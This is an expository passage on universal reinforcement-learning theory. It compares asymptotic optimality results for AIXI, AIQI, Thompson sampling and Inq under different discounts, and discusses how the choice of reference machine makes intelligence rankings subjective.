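This is enough only if a fixed number of steps covers nearly everything the agent cares about. Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *bounded horizon*. For every ε above 0, there must be a number of steps $m$, the same at every age, beyond which at most a fraction ε of the agent's remaining weight lies. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 1%, $m$ is 90. Under quadratic weights, an agent at step $t$ needs $99t$ steps to use up 99% of its remaining weight, so no single $m$ works at every age. They suspect that Inq would fail with a growing horizon, and more tentatively that every other agent would too, but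 they prove neither.

Cohen and colleagues also report that, according to Leike and colleagues (2016), Thompson sampling is weakly but not strongly optimal in all computable environments. An agent that uses this method picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Cohen and colleagues do not say which discounts the result covers, so it is unclear from their summary whether Thompson sampling avoids the problem of growing horizons.

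In their simulations, Cohen and colleagues used γ = 0.99 but let the agents plan only six steps ahead. Thompson sampling did about as well as Inq in a 10-by-10 maze but worse in a 20-by-20 one. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the Thompson sampling agent often sampled an environment in which the source of reward was more than six steps away, and then moved at random. If so, the limit on search depth caused the worse result, even though every agent had the same discount.

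*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a slightly weaker guarantee for an agent called AIQI. For any chosen tolerance ε above 0, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value. Unlike AIXI, AIQI has no model of the environment and directly predicts the discounted sum of rewards that will follow each action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. The proof assumes that the predictors AIQI considers include the correct one for its own future rewards.

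The designer has to know the discount before building AIQI. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the theorem allows at most one random choice in 2,000 steps, and the agent has to predict sums of rewards over about 150 steps. For the same tolerance and γ = 0.999, the limit is one random choice in 100,000 steps, and the sums cover about 11,500 steps. If someone changes γ later, AIQI will have predicted the wrong sums and has to work out new predictions from its history. AIXI could keep its mixture ξ and just make new plans. The separation between beliefs and discount is therefore a feature of AIXI's design that other learning agents can lack.

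The guarantee for AIQI also covers non-geometric discounts if the ratio of each weight to the previous one eventually stays below some number less than 1. Hutter's earlier theorem on self-optimizing policies requires that ratio to approach 1, so no discount meets both conditions.

| Result | Environments | Discount | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter's self-optimizing policies | The next observation depends only on the current one and the action, and no mistake is permanent | Ratio of successive weights approaches 1, as with quadratic weights | Eventually as good as an agent that knows the environment |
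| Lattimore and Hutter | Deterministic and computable | Any computable discount | No deterministic policy is strongly optimal |
| Lattimore and Hutter | Deterministic and computable | Quadratic | No deterministic policy is weakly optimal |
| Lattimore and Hutter | Deterministic and computable | Geometric | A weakly optimal policy exists |
| Cohen and colleagues | All computable, including random ones | Bounded horizon, as with geometric weights | A randomised policy is strongly optimal |
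| *A Model-Free Universal AI* | Any class for which the agent considers the correct predictor | Geometric, or a similarly bounded ratio | The difference is eventually at most ε |

The two conditions on the ratio conflict because the environments differ. In Hutter's simpler environments, the agent can always recover from a mistake, and the experiments it needs do not get longer as it ages, so they take up a smaller share of its horizon as the horizon grows. The class of all computable environments includes some where the necessary experiment grows with the horizon, so its share never becomes small.

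### Judging an agent by its own discount

AIXI is defined for every discount whose weights have a finite sum. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that a best policy exists for every such discount, given bounded rewards and finitely many actions and observations. The same beliefs and planning rule can therefore be combined with geometric, quadratic or other weights, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

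The learning theorems might still seem to be evidence against treating patience as part of the goal. If an agent's discount determines whether it is guaranteed to learn to act well, the discount appears to affect its intelligence.

But the theorems measure each agent by its own discount, so a short-sighted agent can meet the guarantee because it has less to learn. In the earlier environment, a late run of moves down, from step $t$ to step $2t$, unlocks a reward of 1. An agent that keeps going up for a reward of 1/2 does badly by quadratic weights. With γ = 0.95, giving up 1/4 per step to unlock the larger reward is worthwhile only if the run lasts no more than about 21 steps. At step 1,000 the run would last 1,000 steps, so the best policy for γ = 0.95 is to go up forever. Both agents may have the same beliefs and take the same actions, yet only the one with γ = 0.95 meets the guarantee.

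Changing the rewards can have the same effect. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that always gives the highest possible reward, whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, including one that learns nothing. This shows that some goals are easier to achieve than others, not that the reward signal is part of the agent's intelligence. By the same reasoning, a guarantee that depends on the discount doesn't show that the discount is part of intelligence.

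A better argument for linking patience to intelligence is that the discount changes what an agent comes to know. In the example with two slot machines, the agent with γ = 0.95 never finds out what the second machine pays, while the agent with quadratic weights does. They start with the same beliefs and update them in the same way, but the patient one ends up better informed. However, an agent's goals always affect what it tries to find out. An agent that didn't care about payouts would not test the second machine either.

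Ranking agents by how much they learn, instead of by reward, still requires a horizon. Orseau proposed knowledge-seeking agents, which choose their actions to gain as much information as possible. These agents have to decide whether a little information now is better than more later. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines them as maximising the information they receive up to a last step $m$, which plays the same role as AIXI's $m_k$.

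An evaluator could also score every agent by one fixed discount, as Jiang and colleagues did with their planners, but would have to choose that discount.

### How the universal machine changes the ranking

A ranking can depend on the choice of reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure descriptions, as well as on the discount. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the machine can change the order of two agents, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

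Leike and Hutter show that without such a restriction the effect can be as large as possible. For example, take any computable policy π, such as always choosing the same action. They construct an environment ν that looks exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, the reward drops to 0 forever. They then mix ν with the original ξ:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

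This is still a universal mixture, since it gives some weight to every computable environment. The environments ν and ξ make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so no observation during that time can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that any departure from π will bring a reward of 0 forever. It therefore expects less than 0.01 from departing, and AIXI keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

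Patience cannot solve this problem, although it solved the one with the untested slot machine. A future in which every reward is 0 is worth nothing under any discount, so even an extremely patient AIXI has no reason to risk it. Even if the belief is completely false, AIXI will not run the experiment that would correct it.

Leike and Hutter conclude that measured intelligence is "entirely subjective". AIXI built with one universal Turing machine can score close to the lowest possible value when its intelligence is measured with a different one. For any computable policy, some machine also gives it a score close to the highest possible value.

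The discount can make AIXI even more sensitive to the machine. For any fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which every policy is optimal. Every program for this machine begins with $m$ extra bits that scramble the agent's actions, with equal weight on every way of scrambling them. The agent therefore expects the same rewards whatever it does during its lifetime. The machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, and the result no longer holds if the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

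So a ranking such as Legg and Hutter's would not be absolute even if everyone agreed on how to weigh early and late rewards. This weakens the objection that treating patience as a goal leaves intelligence without a single scale, because there was no such scale anyway. The choice of machine still differs from the choice of discount, because the machine determines what an agent initially expects, and expectations can be true or false. An agent with the dogmatic belief above could learn that it was wrong by departing from π once, but no observation could show the impatient copy of AIμ that its γ is wrong.

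Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the choice of universal machine, because the class of computable environments is the same for all of them. Leike and Hutter, in their paper on knowledge-seeking, called weak asymptotic optimality the "only known nontrivial objective notion of optimality" for agents in general environments. It is objective with respect to the machine, but every value in its definition still includes the agent's discount.
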